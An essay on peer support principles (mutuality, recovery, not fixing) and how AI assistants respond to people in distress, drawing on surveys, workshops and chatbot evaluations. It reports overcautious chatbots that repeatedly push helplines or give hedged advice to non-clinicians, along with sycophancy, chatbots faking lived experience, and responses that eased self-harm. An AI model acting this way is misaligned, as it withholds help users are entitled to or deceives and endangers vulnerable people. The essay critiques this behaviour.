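# Peer support principles and how AI assistants respond to people in distress

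## Peer support, recovery and how people use AI assistants in distress

Peer support is help that people give and receive based on shared experience of mental distress, outside the roles of clinician and patient. Peer supporters may be paid or volunteer, and they draw openly on their own distress and recovery. The practice developed in the United States alongside psychiatric services and partly in opposition to them, and over several decades its practitioners wrote down what they think makes good support. Those principles are relevant to a newer source of help, AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Large numbers of people describe their distress to these general-purpose programs, which were not built as mental health services, and the companies that make them have to decide how the programs should respond.

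### From ex-patients' groups to a definition

*Defining “Peer Support”* (Penney, 2018) traces the practice to informal self-help and consciousness-raising groups that former psychiatric patients organised in the 1970s. They met in apartments, libraries and church basements, and rarely in places connected with the mental health system. Many had come away from treatment feeling powerless, and their meetings were political as well as personal. They took ideas from the civil rights, women's and gay and lesbian movements, and from disabled people's Independent Living movement, which attributed disability more to physical and social barriers than to a person's impairment. Ex-patients could apply this idea to themselves because some of their suffering came from the diagnosis and from how other people treated them afterwards. This made their groups different from, for example, a cancer support group,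 where members concentrate on coping with the illness.

During the 1980s and 1990s some of these groups became independent nonprofit organisations with government funding, and funders wanted to know what they were paying for. Shery Mead, who had founded three peer support programmes in New Hampshire, did much to define it. *Peer Support* (Mead, Hilton and Curtis, 2001) defines it as a system of giving and receiving help that rests on "respect, shared responsibility, and mutual agreement of what is helpful". Mutual agreement is the demanding part, because the helper cannot decide alone what counts as help. Shared responsibility means that the person in distress is also responsible for how the relationship goes, and Mead, Hilton and Curtis expect the two people to challenge each other once they have built some trust. The two share the experience of emotional and psychological pain, and diagnosis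 plays no part in the definition.

Mead and colleagues acknowledged that peers do not automatically behave this way. They described members of peer-run centres who responded to someone in crisis much as hospital staff had once responded to them, sometimes even suggesting more medication. They attributed this to fear, which leads people to try to control behaviour that frightens them. Someone who has had hallucinations may still be unable to stay calm with a person who self-harms. Mead and colleagues therefore thought shared experience was not enough, and wanted training that would help peers tolerate their own discomfort.

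### Recovery and cure

In the peer support literature, recovery means building a self-directed and meaningful life whether or not symptoms end, so a person who still hears voices can be well into recovery. The *National Practice Guidelines for Peer Supporters* (2013) opens with a definition from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, a US federal agency, that does not require symptoms to stop. It describes recovery as a process of change in which people improve their health, "live a self-directed life" and work towards their full potential.

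Mead and colleagues go further, insisting that people "can and do get well". They object to researchers crediting former patients with only a "functional" healing, measured by housing, employment and social integration. In their account, people have to outgrow the role of "mental patient", an identity they absorb from the way services and neighbours treat them. One woman at a peer centre told them that she had lived alone with her voices until she learned that she would need a job to see her children, so she took one at an art supply shop. Measured by employment, she would have counted as a success, but every day she exhausted herself copying the movements of people on the bus and behind the counter so that she would not stand out.

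A helper who aims at recovery, rather than only at cure, should ask whether the person has more say over their own life than before, as well as whether their symptoms are easing. A response that lowers the immediate risk can still leave the person with no more say, or with less.

### Mutual aid and paid peer work

Penney distinguishes two different arrangements that researchers call "peer support". One is the mutual aid that the ex-patients' groups developed, in which people meet as equals and either may help the other. The other is the employment of people with psychiatric histories in conventional mental health programmes. New York State created a civil service title for "peer specialists" in 1993, after a Bronx study in which they joined teams of case managers. The large expansion came later. In 2007 federal officials explained to the states how Medicaid, the public insurance programme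 for people on low incomes, could pay for peer support. By 2015 Medicaid was paying for it in 31 states and the District of Columbia.

The officials' letter also made the term less clear by treating whatever a "qualified peer support provider" did as peer support. Penney argues that much of this work is not peer support. Peer staff may do the same case management as their colleagues, do clerical work, or drive the van. They rarely receive training in the principles that the ex-patients' groups developed, and they usually have the same hierarchical relationship with service users as other staff do.

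Judging from Penney's history, who sets the terms of the relationship seems to matter most, and an employer with its own procedures tends to set them. Wages themselves do not seem to be the problem, since the peer-run organisations of the 1980s and 1990s also took government money. New York's peer specialist posts began with a real intention to carry the movement's values into paid work, but clinicians and administrators who did not understand or support those values often compromised them. The distinction between being paid and working on an employer's terms affects how to read the trials of peer support, since nearly all of them concern peer staff in conventional services.

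### The twelve values of 2013

Thousands of peer supporters were working under different job descriptions, so the International Association of Peer Supporters led a consortium of organisations in writing common standards, the *National Practice Guidelines for Peer Supporters*. The consortium collected values through website and newsletter appeals, informal gatherings, a literature search, six focus groups and surveys, which it also translated into Spanish. More than 800 people answered the surveys, and nearly 1,000 peer supporters took part in the surveys and focus groups combined. Of the respondents, 98% approved the key values. The *National Practice Guidelines* pَair each value with a practice.

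| | Value: peer support is… | Practice | Examined later under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voluntary | Support choice | Agency |
| 2 | Hopeful | Share hope | |
| 3 | Open-minded | Withhold judgement about others | |
| 4 | Empathetic | Listen with emotional sensitivity | |
| 5 | Respectful | Be curious and embrace diversity | |
| 6 | A means of change | Educate and advocate | |
| 7 | Honest and direct | Address difficult issues with care and compassion | Mutuality |
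| 8 | Mutual and reciprocal | Encourage peers to give and receive | Mutuality |
| 9 | Equal in power | Embody equality | Mutuality |
| 10 | Focused on strengths | See what is strong, not what is wrong | Not fixing |
| 11 | Transparent | Set clear expectations and use plain language | |
| 12 | Person-driven | Focus on the person, not the problems | Agency |

Mutuality is a relationship in which both people give, receive, learn, speak honestly and share power, so it covers the seventh, eighth and ninth values. Agency, a person's ability to make and act on their own decisions, underlies the first and the twelfth. Not fixing means declining to take over a person's problem or push a solution before understanding what they want. It appears among the practices under the tenth value rather than as a separate value: peer supporters "don't fix or do for others what they can do for themselves".

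Two of the guidelines' less prominent instructions matter in a crisis. Peer supporters "do not evaluate or assess others", and they speak up for choice when they see coercion in any mental health or substance use service. The guidelines contain no exception for emergencies, so a worker who took both instructions literally would have trouble completing a suicide risk checklist or sending an ambulance to someone who had refused one.

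The 98% figure measures agreement among working peer supporters and does not include the people they support. It is also easier to approve of a value in a survey than to practise it in a busy clinic. Still, the figure is a better basis than most for claiming that a profession shares a set of principles.

### How many people bring distress to AI assistants

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that one in ten US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they used chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30 the share was one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that nearly one in five had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Jonathan Cantor said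 in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) that many seemed to do so without any parent, clinician or other adult knowing.

These shares cover everything from a bad week to an emergency. The main figure for suicidal thoughts specifically still comes from a company's own data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rate. If the 0.15% rate still held, about 1.35 million people a week would have conversations with those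 explicit indicators.

The estimate is uncertain, and OpenAI warned that it might change materially. Rare events are hard to count. If a condition affects one person in 10,000, a test that is right 99% of the time will flag about a hundred healthy people for every person who has it. The count can also be too low, since a search for explicit statements misses people who only hint. Even if the true number were half the estimate, it would be very large.

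### What people in crisis reported

These figures don't show why people go to a chatbot or what happens next. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports written accounts of both from 53 US adults, recruited in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. Respondents had to have used an AI system during a mental health crisis. The researchers described a crisis as an acute, overwhelming emotional state, with or without suicidal thoughts, that disrupts normal functioning and that a person's usual ways of coping cannot contain.

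Each respondent picked the most memorable occasion and answered open-ended questions about it in chronological order. This took about 45 minutes, and each received a $50 gift card. Researchers coded each account for what set off the crisis, why the person chose AI, what they asked for and what they did afterwards. Of the respondents, 70% were 35 or younger, two-thirds were women, and a third had household incomes below $30,000. About 68% had used ChatGPT on the occasion they described.

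For 40% of them, the crisis began with a bereavement, an infidelity or a family fight. An existing condition had worsened for 28%, and 25% described feeling generally overwhelmed. Four people, or 8%, had turned to the chatbot while experiencing active suicidal ideation.

Their reasons for choosing a machine fell into three groups. A third feared that people would judge them, 32% could not reach a professional or anyone close to them at the time, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. The 32% included people who had a regular therapist. Few were entirely alone, since only 7.5% had never tried turning to friends in a crisis and 15% had never tried family. But the people available were often not the right ones to talk to about the problem. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend, who was also the source of the distress. Another was in distress about being LGBTQ+ and had not come out to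 family or friends.

Once in the conversation, 44% mainly wanted to vent. They ranted, used the chatbot as a journal, or told it everything they were anxious about. Another 19% wanted advice, which was often practical. One person reasoned through whether to end a friendship and then asked for help writing the message, and another wanted help getting out of bed and brushing their teeth. A further 11% asked for facts about symptoms. A listener who held back from solving problems would have been about right for the largest group, but might have infuriated the person who could not get out of bed.

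Afterwards, 60% took what Ajmani and colleagues call an evidence-based positive action, a step that earlier research supports as a way of getting through a crisis. This includes the 22% who used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, the 20% who sought professional care and the 18% who talked to a "peer". Here "peer" means a friend, relative or similar contact, so the figure is not evidence that anyone reached a peer supporter as defined in the 2013 guidelines. Together, those who sought professional care or talked to a peer make up 38%, or about 20 people. Another 16% went to sleep, which Ajmani and colleagues count as a lesser outcome but still a sign that the danger had eased.

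None of the survey's 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when their chatbot had kept recommending one. One respondent grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", gave up and went to bed. With a sample this small, a true rate of about 5% could still have produced this result, even before allowing for how respondents were recruited. More than half had never tried a helpline in any crisis, and most were not suicidal on the occasion they described. The survey therefore gives no evidence that helplines fail the people who call them, but it does suggest that naming a helpline is a weak way to get people to call. Chatbots now almost always name one. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 simulated conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, and every conversation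 included a referral to outside help.

Most of the 53 people (42, or 79%) were somewhat or extremely satisfied, and the average satisfaction score was 4.11 out of 5. One person called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" until they could ring their therapist in the morning. Another regularly relied on a chatbot but found this too embarrassing to admit.

Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 mental health experts: six clinicians and ten advocates for particular communities. The experts agreed that turning to a chatbot in a crisis is a way of seeking help and should be treated as one, but they worried more than the respondents did about what happens next. An advocate for people with obsessive compulsive disorder pointed out that seeking reassurance can itself be a compulsion, which a chatbot will reinforce if it keeps giving reassurance. The same advocate runs an in-person support group and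 thought human connection was valuable partly because it is harder than talking to a chatbot. A clinician wanted chatbots to offer resources that fit the person's circumstances and not to act as therapists.

The paper concludes from both sets of material that a responsible AI response to a crisis should make the person readier to take a positive action while calming any intention to do harm. For example, the chatbot might help someone choose one person to contact and work out what to say. The paper concedes that this may not suit someone who needs immediate escalation, and it leaves open how a system should identify such cases. This standard is close to peer support in its patience, but under Mead and colleagues' definition of peer support, the two people decide together what would help. Here the designers have largely decided in advance that the goal is contact with other people, and the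 user's part is to become ready for it.

The evidence for the "bridge" is weak. Respondents selected themselves through a mental health organisation's mailing list, and only people who had already used AI were eligible. They described events from memory, and the researchers did not ask for transcripts, so no one can check what the chatbots wrote. There was no comparison group, so the person who rang their therapist in the morning might have done so anyway. People whose crises ended worst could not take part. Several authors work for Microsoft, which makes the assistant Copilot. Only four respondents were in active suicidal ideation, so the survey provides very little evidence about the situation that crisis referrals exist for.

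*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger survey, fills part of that gap. It covered 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. People with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported broadly similar benefits, but those with such thoughts reported relying on AI more and receiving more responses that made harm easier. Evidently, users can report high satisfaction and still be harmed. Participants overall ranked honesty above warmth, and the more severe their condition, the less they wanted the system to escalate to crisis services.

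Most of them were already receiving clinical care, so lack of access is a poor explanation for their use of AI. The most common reason they gave was that they did not want to burden other people. That fear is itself a risk, since in one established theory of suicide, the belief that others would be better off without you contributes to the wish to die. A chatbot avoids the fear because there is nobody to burden. Peer supporters address it by expecting the person to help others in turn, and the *National Practice Guidelines for Peer Supporters* call the ability to give as well as receive a fundamental human need.

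## Mutuality, and whether an AI assistant can offer any of it

Mutuality has five parts: shared experience, giving and receiving, shared power, honest disagreement, and shared responsibility for the relationship. The expectation that people will help others in turn is only one of them. The five tend to occur together between two people, but an AI assistant might have some and lack others, so it helps to consider them separately.

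### The five parts

In *Understanding Peerness in Recovery-Oriented Mental Health Care*, Corrigan counts someone as having lived experience when symptoms and treatment have affected their daily life and their sense of who they are. Sharing a diagnosis is therefore not enough to make someone a peer. Other people can't see this experience, so peer supporters have to talk about it before it can help. The listener then feels recognized and has evidence that someone who was once in a similar state has since done things they cared about. Corrigan's examples include working at Walmart and volunteering at a homeless shelter.

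People give and receive help differently in mutual aid groups than in paid peer support. Members of a mutual aid group talk about their current problems and accept help with them. They also benefit from helping others, which researchers call the helper principle. Paid peer supporters share only the parts of their story that serve the other person, and they do not ask that person for advice on their own troubles.

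Mead and colleagues doubted that a group achieves shared power by declaring everyone equal. Peer centres still have directors, staff and members, and a person's education, confidence or job can give them influence that nobody mentions. If the group never discusses these differences, members keep quiet for fear of retribution. Mead and colleagues also objected to boundaries borrowed from professionals. Their example was paid peer staff who would refuse to give a home phone number to members who were old friends and had been ringing them for years.

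Honest disagreement means that the listener and the person telling the story discuss what it means, and each says what they think without treating the other as fragile. This depends on both people sharing responsibility for the relationship. A helper who believes that one frank remark could cause a suicide has taken on all of that responsibility, and will stop saying what they mean.

### Empathy, validation and sycophancy

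A helper can sound kind without offering any mutuality. Empathy means understanding what another person feels and responding to it, which a nurse can do without revealing anything personal. Validation means telling someone that their reaction makes sense, and it can also go in only one direction. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them even when this makes their answers less accurate, can look like empathy or validation, but it rules out the challenge that Mead and colleagues wanted. Someone who says that all their friends secretly despise them, for example, needs a listener who takes the hurt seriously and is also willing to ask how they know.

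AI models could already write kindly worded replies in 2023. In *The Role of AI in Peer Support for Young People*, Young, Jawara and colleagues (2024) showed 622 Americans aged 18 to 24 four messages asking for help, each with four replies, without telling them who wrote each one. One reply had actually been sent by a young person, one was written by a researcher in the role of an adult mentor, using a crisis line's training materials, one by a clinical psychologist, and one by the free version of ChatGPT. Participants preferred ChatGPT's replies to the messages about relationships, self-expression and physical health, and the mentor's reply to the message about suicidal thoughts.

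Models have changed too much since then for this ranking to apply to current assistants, but the design is still useful as a contrast. The researchers hid the writers' identities and stopped after one reply, so they could compare wording but not relationships.

### The argument that an assistant cannot be a peer

Mutuality requires that both sides have been through distress and have something at stake in the relationship. An AI assistant meets neither condition, so no relationship with one is mutual, however well it writes.

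Peer support requires shared experience, but the experiences need not be identical. Mead and colleagues listed "over-relating" among the common mistakes of peer groups. People who tell each other that they have had exactly the same experience tend to go on relating as mental patients and lose sight of the rest of their lives. A supporter who has never heard voices may still be a good peer for someone who does, because that supporter knows what it was like to stop being a patient. An AI assistant has no such experience, though, like a library, it can usefully pass on what other people have written about theirs.

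A stronger objection to requiring a stake is that Corrigan's paid peer supporters receive no help from the people they support. If they are still peers, receiving help cannot be essential. Penney would answer that much paid peer work is not peer support. A less drastic answer is that paid and volunteer supporters have a stake even when they receive no help in return. For *I'm Not Able to Be There for You*, Sim and Choo (2026) interviewed 20 trained peer supporters in Singapore, who described burnout and anxiety about saying the wrong thing. One supporter, when dealing with personal troubles, would sometimes tell people, "I'm sorry, I'm not able to be there for you." The requirement therefore survives in a weaker form, in which the helper need not receive help but must be someone the relationship can affect.

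The remaining claim is that an assistant has neither experience nor stake. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system could have experiences of any kind, but the argument does not depend on the answer, because even a system with some inner life would not have lost a job after a hospital stay or watched a neighbour start to avoid it. The company behind the assistant does have a stake, since it wants users to return and wants to avoid lawsuits. But those interests make the relationship less equal, much as an employer's procedures do in paid peer work.

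I think the argument is right that an assistant cannot be a peer. It has less bearing on honesty and power, which depend on how the two sides behave as well as on what they have lived through.

### Authority and trust in the New Jersey workshops

Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, asked peer supporters and the people they support how AI would affect their relationship. They worked with Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey, a peer-run organisation dating from 1984. The organisation was interested in a tool built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The tool would recommend services, activities and benefits, and a peer specialist would go through the recommendations with the person they were supporting.

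Sixteen peer specialists and ten service users took part, and the two groups met separately so that each could speak freely. The researchers held nine online workshops of two to five people and two individual interviews, and most sessions lasted about an hour. They used comicboarding, in which people respond to short, unfinished comic strips, because it requires little reading skill or technical knowledge. The strips showed what the tool could do, what data it would need and how it would learn from feedback. At each stage, participants named opportunities, risks and ways to reduce those risks.

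Participants said that people accept a peer specialist's guidance because the specialist has lived through something similar, listens, and shares responsibility for what happens next, not because of credentials. Peng and colleagues call this relational authority. Participants thought AI could strengthen or weaken it, depending on whether the peer specialist or the software seemed to be in charge.

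Participants worried that a confident tone might lead service users to trust the software over the person supporting them, and lead peer specialists to defer to it against their own knowledge. Vocabulary also worried them, because they expected models to default to words such as "patient" and "compliance", which bring back the hierarchy that peer support tries to remove. One peer specialist feared that a colleague would sit typing in front of somebody instead of finding out what that person needed.

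They also expected that the human would be blamed for the software's mistakes. One peer specialist asked a model for a housing authority's details and got two wrong web addresses, a street address that did not seem to exist and a dead phone number. A service user who acted on information like that would be harmed, and would probably blame the peer specialist who had passed it on. Peer specialists have no professional title to protect them when this happens.

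Participants also thought the tool could help by putting dense information into plainer, warmer language. Exploring it together could make the relationship more equal, since both people would be learning. They wanted conversation to come first, with the tool limited mostly to preparation and follow-up, and they wanted service users to decide whether it was used at all.

The participants reacted to comics about a tool and had not tried the tool itself. None of the ten service users had used generative AI in peer support, and five had never used it anywhere. The researchers reached them through peer specialists' networks, which probably left out people who had given up on the organisation. The setting also differs from using ChatGPT alone at night, with no peer specialist to catch a mistake. The worries about tone and vocabulary probably still apply there, because they concern the words themselves.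 The findings about trust passing from a person to a tool apply less well, because no such person is involved.

Two of Peng's co-authors, Margaret Swarbrick of Rutgers University and Nev Jones of the University of Pittsburgh, also wrote a policy paper for the journal *Psychiatric Services*. According to Rutgers' *Keeping the "Human" in Human Services*, they accept that AI could widen access and relieve peer supporters of paperwork. They are concerned about standalone "peer support" chatbots, which they distinguish from human peer support that makes some use of AI. Swarbrick says such chatbots lack lived experience, empathy and the capacity for ethical judgement. The two recommend training in peer support values as well as in the software, and organisational policies that define AI's supporting role and cover crises. Because the authorship overlaps, their paper does not independently confirm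 the workshops' findings.

### What an assistant can still do

Even without a personal history or anything at stake, an assistant can be candid about its limits, disagree openly, ask what would help, and avoid claiming authority it does not have.

Asking what someone wants may even be easier for software than for people. Greaves and Colucci (2025), in *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, interviewed 13 people from Shout, a British text line, about an imagined "artificial volunteer". Nine were volunteers, and the others had support, training, supervisory or clinical roles. One interviewee who supports other volunteers said conversations often go wrong because the volunteer assumes they know what the texter wants and never asks. She hoped an AI would ask every time. A peer specialist in New Jersey said the way to do it is to find the main worry, ask what outcome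 the person wants, and check at each step whether the direction still feels right.

An assistant can avoid false authority partly through its wording, by offering its reading of a situation as a guess for the user to correct and leaving out diagnostic labels the user has not used. Disagreement is harder. A challenge is worth very little if the assistant gives way at the first objection. It should change its answer when the user supplies a fact or a reason, but not when the user is merely displeased. Even then, its disagreement means less than a friend's, because a friend who says something unwelcome risks the friendship, and the listener can take that as a sign of care.

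Good doctors do all of these things, but we don't usually call their relationships with patients mutual, because one side can do them alone. So what remains of mutuality is mostly a respectful way of giving help. Power is still partly shared, because a user can ignore the assistant, correct it or leave, which a patient on a locked ward cannot do. But the user cannot renegotiate the rules that the company has given the assistant.

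An AI assistant can offer very little shared responsibility. The supporters whom Sim and Choo interviewed judged AI less by how empathetic it seemed than by how it affected risk, workload and accountability. One thought it might help people whose distress was between one and three on a ten-point scale, but that anyone worse off would see the letters without reading them. Supporters who use AI suggestions still have to catch the errors, and someone using an assistant alone has to do so without help, possibly when they are least able to.

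### When an assistant says "I've been there"

Some AI systems do write as if they had lived experience. Swarbrick mentions a chatbot, tested by researchers in Korea, that presents itself as someone who has recovered from an eating disorder. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) examines the replies models write when prompted to sound like a fellow caregiver. It points out that these replies take the form of self-disclosure without any experience behind it.

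There is a case for allowing this. The same paper cites research in which a single self-disclosure by a chatbot led users to disclose more, and someone who discloses more may get more relevant help. Shout also trains its human volunteers to convey care through wording, and texters have asked nearly all of them whether they are an AI. If people often can't tell a human from an AI, a comforting sentence from an AI might seem harmless.

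But a false disclosure gets users to reveal more only because they wrongly believe someone has confided in them. Other research that the paper cites found that AI-written empathy convinces people until they learn its source, so the comfort may collapse later, perhaps during a crisis. A peer supporter's story is valuable partly as evidence that recovery happens, which is presumably why the guidelines that Corrigan summarises ask supporters to use concrete experiences and avoid exaggeration. An invented recovery can't provide that evidence, even if the user never learns it was invented. A fictional character whom the user has knowingly chosen is less deceptive but can't provide it either.

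An honest assistant can get some of the same benefit by attributing the experience to the people who had it. It might write that some people who returned to work after a breakdown have described the first weeks as the worst, then ask whether that is true for this user. The accounts would have to be real. The question also guards against over-relating by leaving room for the user's experience to be different.

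### When a user asks whether it understands

An AI assistant overclaims if it tells someone in distress, without qualification, that it can offer mutuality. A flat denial may be accurate but could hurt them. One Shout volunteer worried that texters who know no person is listening might feel that nobody in the world cares about them.

A user who asks whether the assistant understands may mean whether it has followed what they said, or whether it knows what the experience feels like. The assistant can answer these questions separately. It can say that it has not lived through anything like the user's experience, summarize what it has understood so far, and ask what it got wrong. This is candid about the assistant's limits and gives the user some control over what happens next.

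Candour can also become tiresome. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbot safety in adolescent mental health conversations, includes an exchange in which a teenage user asks a chatbot to say "I love you". The chatbot will not present the words as its own feeling and offers "You are loved" instead. The teenager replies that they know the chatbot can't mean it. The chatbot explains the distinction again, and once more after the teenager says that hearing the words without the explanation would make the night less bad.

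The chatbot was right not to claim love, since a lonely teenager might hold on to the words and forget the caveat. But the teenager had already shown that they understood, and after the first explanation the chatbot would have done better to ask what was making the night so bad. It was also inconsistent, because in the same exchange it wrote "I'm here with you right now", which suggests that someone is present, without adding a caveat.

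### When a user chooses an assistant because it cannot be burdened

For people who fear burdening others, the lack of reciprocity is the attraction. Ajmani and colleagues found this fear among chatbot users, and Shout's workers often meet it in texters, who apologise to volunteers for making them listen. Several interviewees thought an artificial volunteer could ease this fear. A trainer thought people who feel shame about sexual abuse might be able to tell a machine what they could not tell a person. Another interviewee argued that AI would probably be safer than nothing for someone at risk who gives up in a four-hour queue.

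Interviewees also saw losses. A texter who got a bot while others got a person might take it as proof that they were not good enough for a human. One volunteer described people who no longer care about themselves but do not want to let down the person at the other end of the conversation. That connection can give them a reason to stay alive, and the volunteer thought it would be hard to get from a computer.

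These are workers' guesses about texters. Greaves and Colucci held the interviews in May 2024 with people who had answered an advertisement about AI, and they warn that crisis workers may see AI as a threat to their role. Some of the doubts are now dated, such as whether AI could cope with someone who struggles to spell or to describe a feeling. The doubt about letting someone down still applies, because it doesn't depend on how capable the software is. The interviewees also wanted humans to supervise any artificial volunteer. Greaves and Colucci point out that telling texters about the supervision could remove much of the artificial volunteer's appeal, including some of the relief at not being a burden.

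Over time, a person who only ever talks to an assistant loses the chance to be useful to someone. Sim and Choo (2025), in *I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself*, describe how supporters benefited from helping others, apparently drawing on the same 20 interviews as their later paper. At least 13 of the supporters had experienced burnout, a mental health condition or suicidal thoughts themselves. One who had a diagnosis found that they coped better by giving time to people who needed to talk. The supporter whose words became the paper's title had felt validated by saying to others what the supporter also needed to hear. Another had once helped a young woman through an unwanted pregnancy that only the two of them knew about. Many years later, when the supporter was getting divorced, the woman offered them a room she had cleared in her own home. She could return the help only because the supporter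 was a person with troubles of their own.

Helping can also wear people down. One of the 20 called the experience "not rewarding at all" and draining, and others burned out, so people who fear being a burden have some reason to. A peer supporter can admit that listening takes effort, say that they want to do it anyway, and ask for something in return. An assistant can truthfully say that the conversation does not tire it, but this does not address the user's belief that they are a burden to people. It also should not invent a need so that the user can feel helpful. It could ask whom the user has helped before, or who might be glad to hear from them, and help them write to that person.

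## Supporting without trying to fix

The *National Practice Guidelines for Peer Supporters* treat not fixing people's problems for them as part of focusing on strengths. Someone who watches another person do what they could have done themselves has less reason to believe that they can do it. The principle applies to decisions as well as tasks. For example, an assistant can help a lonely user write to a friend without deciding for them that writing is the answer.

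### From helping to learning together

Intentional Peer Support, a training programme developed by Shery Mead, questions the idea of help itself. Its slides in *As a Framework for Building Community* (2014) list what a helper tends to assume: that there is a problem, that it needs fixing, and that the helper knows what the other person needs. The programme aims for both people to learn from each other instead. It illustrates this with two musicians. One plays a melody with a few odd notes, and the other insists on a different tune until the first gives up and copies it. In another version, the second musician gets curious about the odd notes and finds a rhythm that goes with them.

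In *Intentional Peer Support*, the programme's workbook, Mead (2014) gives habit, as well as fear, as a reason peers slip into fixing. People whose helpers did things for them, or treated them as fragile, may come to think that this is what help means. Doing something for a person in need also feels good, and powerful. Mead wants the two people to talk about what each is moving towards, because a conversation about getting away from problems stays focused on the problems. This may be true of someone who has spent years as a patient, but it is less convincing for someone facing eviction, whose problem will remain however they talk about it.

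Peer supporters say they struggle not to fix people's problems. *Peer Support Practice in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Scott, Doughty and Kahi, 2011) draws on interviews with supporters and managers at 14 services. One interviewee admitted to being "still a fix it person" despite trying not to be. A manager found that long-serving staff had the most trouble stepping back because they knew so much, so the team held regular refresher training. At another service, a new supporter was upset at having to watch people go through painful steps that the supporter could have helped them skip. The manager replied that people need to learn from their own choices, and that the supporter's job is to stay with them while they do. This advice is reasonable when someone takes the wrong job or trusts the wrong flatmate, but it works much less well when the person can't undo the mistake.

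### The righting reflex

Miller and Rollnick (2013), in *Motivational Interviewing*, similarly warn counsellors about the "righting reflex", a helper's desire to fix what seems wrong with someone and quickly set them on a better course. In motivational interviewing, a counselling method first developed in alcohol treatment, the counsellor instead draws out the client's own reasons for changing.

Miller and Rollnick think the reflex to fix someone's problem backfires because most people who need to change are ambivalent. A heavy drinker usually knows the arguments for stopping but also has reasons to carry on. When a counsellor argues for stopping, the drinker tends to answer "yes, but" and give those reasons. People also tend to believe what they hear themselves say, so the drinker may leave the conversation more attached to drinking than before. Miller and Rollnick demonstrate this with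 an exercise in which one person names a change they feel torn about, and a helper lists reasons for it, explains how to do it and urges them on. By their estimate, about one person in 20 finds this useful, while most feel annoyed, defensive or powerless. People respond much better to a partner who asks why they would want to change and how they might do it, then summarises their answers. These are trainers' impressions from workshops, and the exercise has no control group.

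The righting reflex overlaps with fixing, but Miller and Rollnick attribute the reflex to kindness, while Mead attributes fixing largely to fear and habit. A motivational interviewer also remains a professional with a direction in mind, whereas in Intentional Peer Support both people are expected to change. Motivational interviewing has far more research behind it, with over 2,000 controlled trials according to the 2023 edition, but those trials concern counselling and can't show that peer support works. Ambivalence also explains only some distress. Someone whose father has just died is not torn between two courses of action, and Miller and Rollnick accept that sometimes it is right just to listen.

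### What not fixing still allows

Supporting someone without fixing their problem can still involve practical help. At one New Zealand drop-in centre, a man looking for work was nervous about phoning an employment agency. The peer supporter went through the pamphlets with him and sat beside him while he rang. The man said he had managed it because the supporter was there. Making the call for him would have been quicker. If the supporter had instead told him it was his responsibility, he probably wouldn't have called.

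Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *Motivational Interviewing*, compare this middle course to hiring a guide in a foreign country. The guide does not choose the destination, but would be useless if they only followed behind. AI models can err towards following the user. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) reports that counsellor models trained to respond well to a reluctant client can become more attuned to the client but less persistent in working towards the client's goal. A user who came for help with drinking less could then get sympathy for their reasons not to start tonight, but little help with starting.

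Under the guidelines, peer supporters still tell people about their options and respect what they decide. One New Zealand manager likes to present six, eight or ten options and have the person make a deliberate choice. Whether a helper is informing or pushing depends partly on how they present the information. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) uses coding rules that classify giving information neutrally as informing. Slanted information or advice counts as persuasion unless the counsellor has permission or makes clear that the client is free to ignore it. Permission can last several minutes, but it lapses if the counsellor changes the subject or starts prescribing a plan.

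Some assistants seem to give ordinary users less than they give professionals. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models 19 mental health cases, with the user appearing as a clinician, a caregiver or the person concerned, and collected 35,055 replies. Many models offered clinicians something like a consultation but gave the others hedged, simplified advice. Simple language may suit a frightened reader, but a person deciding about their own treatment has at least as good a claim to the fuller answer as a clinician does, and should be able to get it by asking.

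Refusing to give advice that someone has asked for is a mistake, though it is easy to defend as a matter of principle. University at Buffalo's *MI Four Tasks* (2024), a training handout, tells counsellors to ask permission before offering suggestions. A direct request already gives that permission, and a supporter who keeps replying "what do you think you should do?" is being evasive. Supporters who try not to fix people's problems may also start to make support conditional on people helping themselves. Scott and colleagues found that some New Zealand supporters had considered ending the service for people who were not active enough in their own recovery. They contrast this with a warning from Patricia Deegan, who introduced the concept of recovery, that programmes built on self-sufficiency can set people up to fail.

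### Joe and Fred

Mead and Kuno wrote two versions of a conversation in *Defining Outcomes for Peer Crisis Response* to show what fixing looks like when someone is suicidal. Joe has no friends, feels miserable all the time and wonders why he should go on living. Case managers have talked him into a few days in hospital before, but this time a friend has persuaded him to try a peer-run crisis service. There he tells Fred, a peer worker, that he is suicidal and that nothing Fred can say will stop him.

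Fred asks what would happen to Joe's children. Joe replies that he is no good for them anyway. Fred says he used to feel suicidal until he wrote a Wellness Recovery Action Plan, a self-help plan that covers triggers and how to respond to them. Now he goes for a walk when he feels low, and he suggests Joe might try the same. Joe has already tried such a plan and got nothing from it. Fred has run out of ideas, and warns Joe that he may have to go to hospital if he can't stop talking about suicide.

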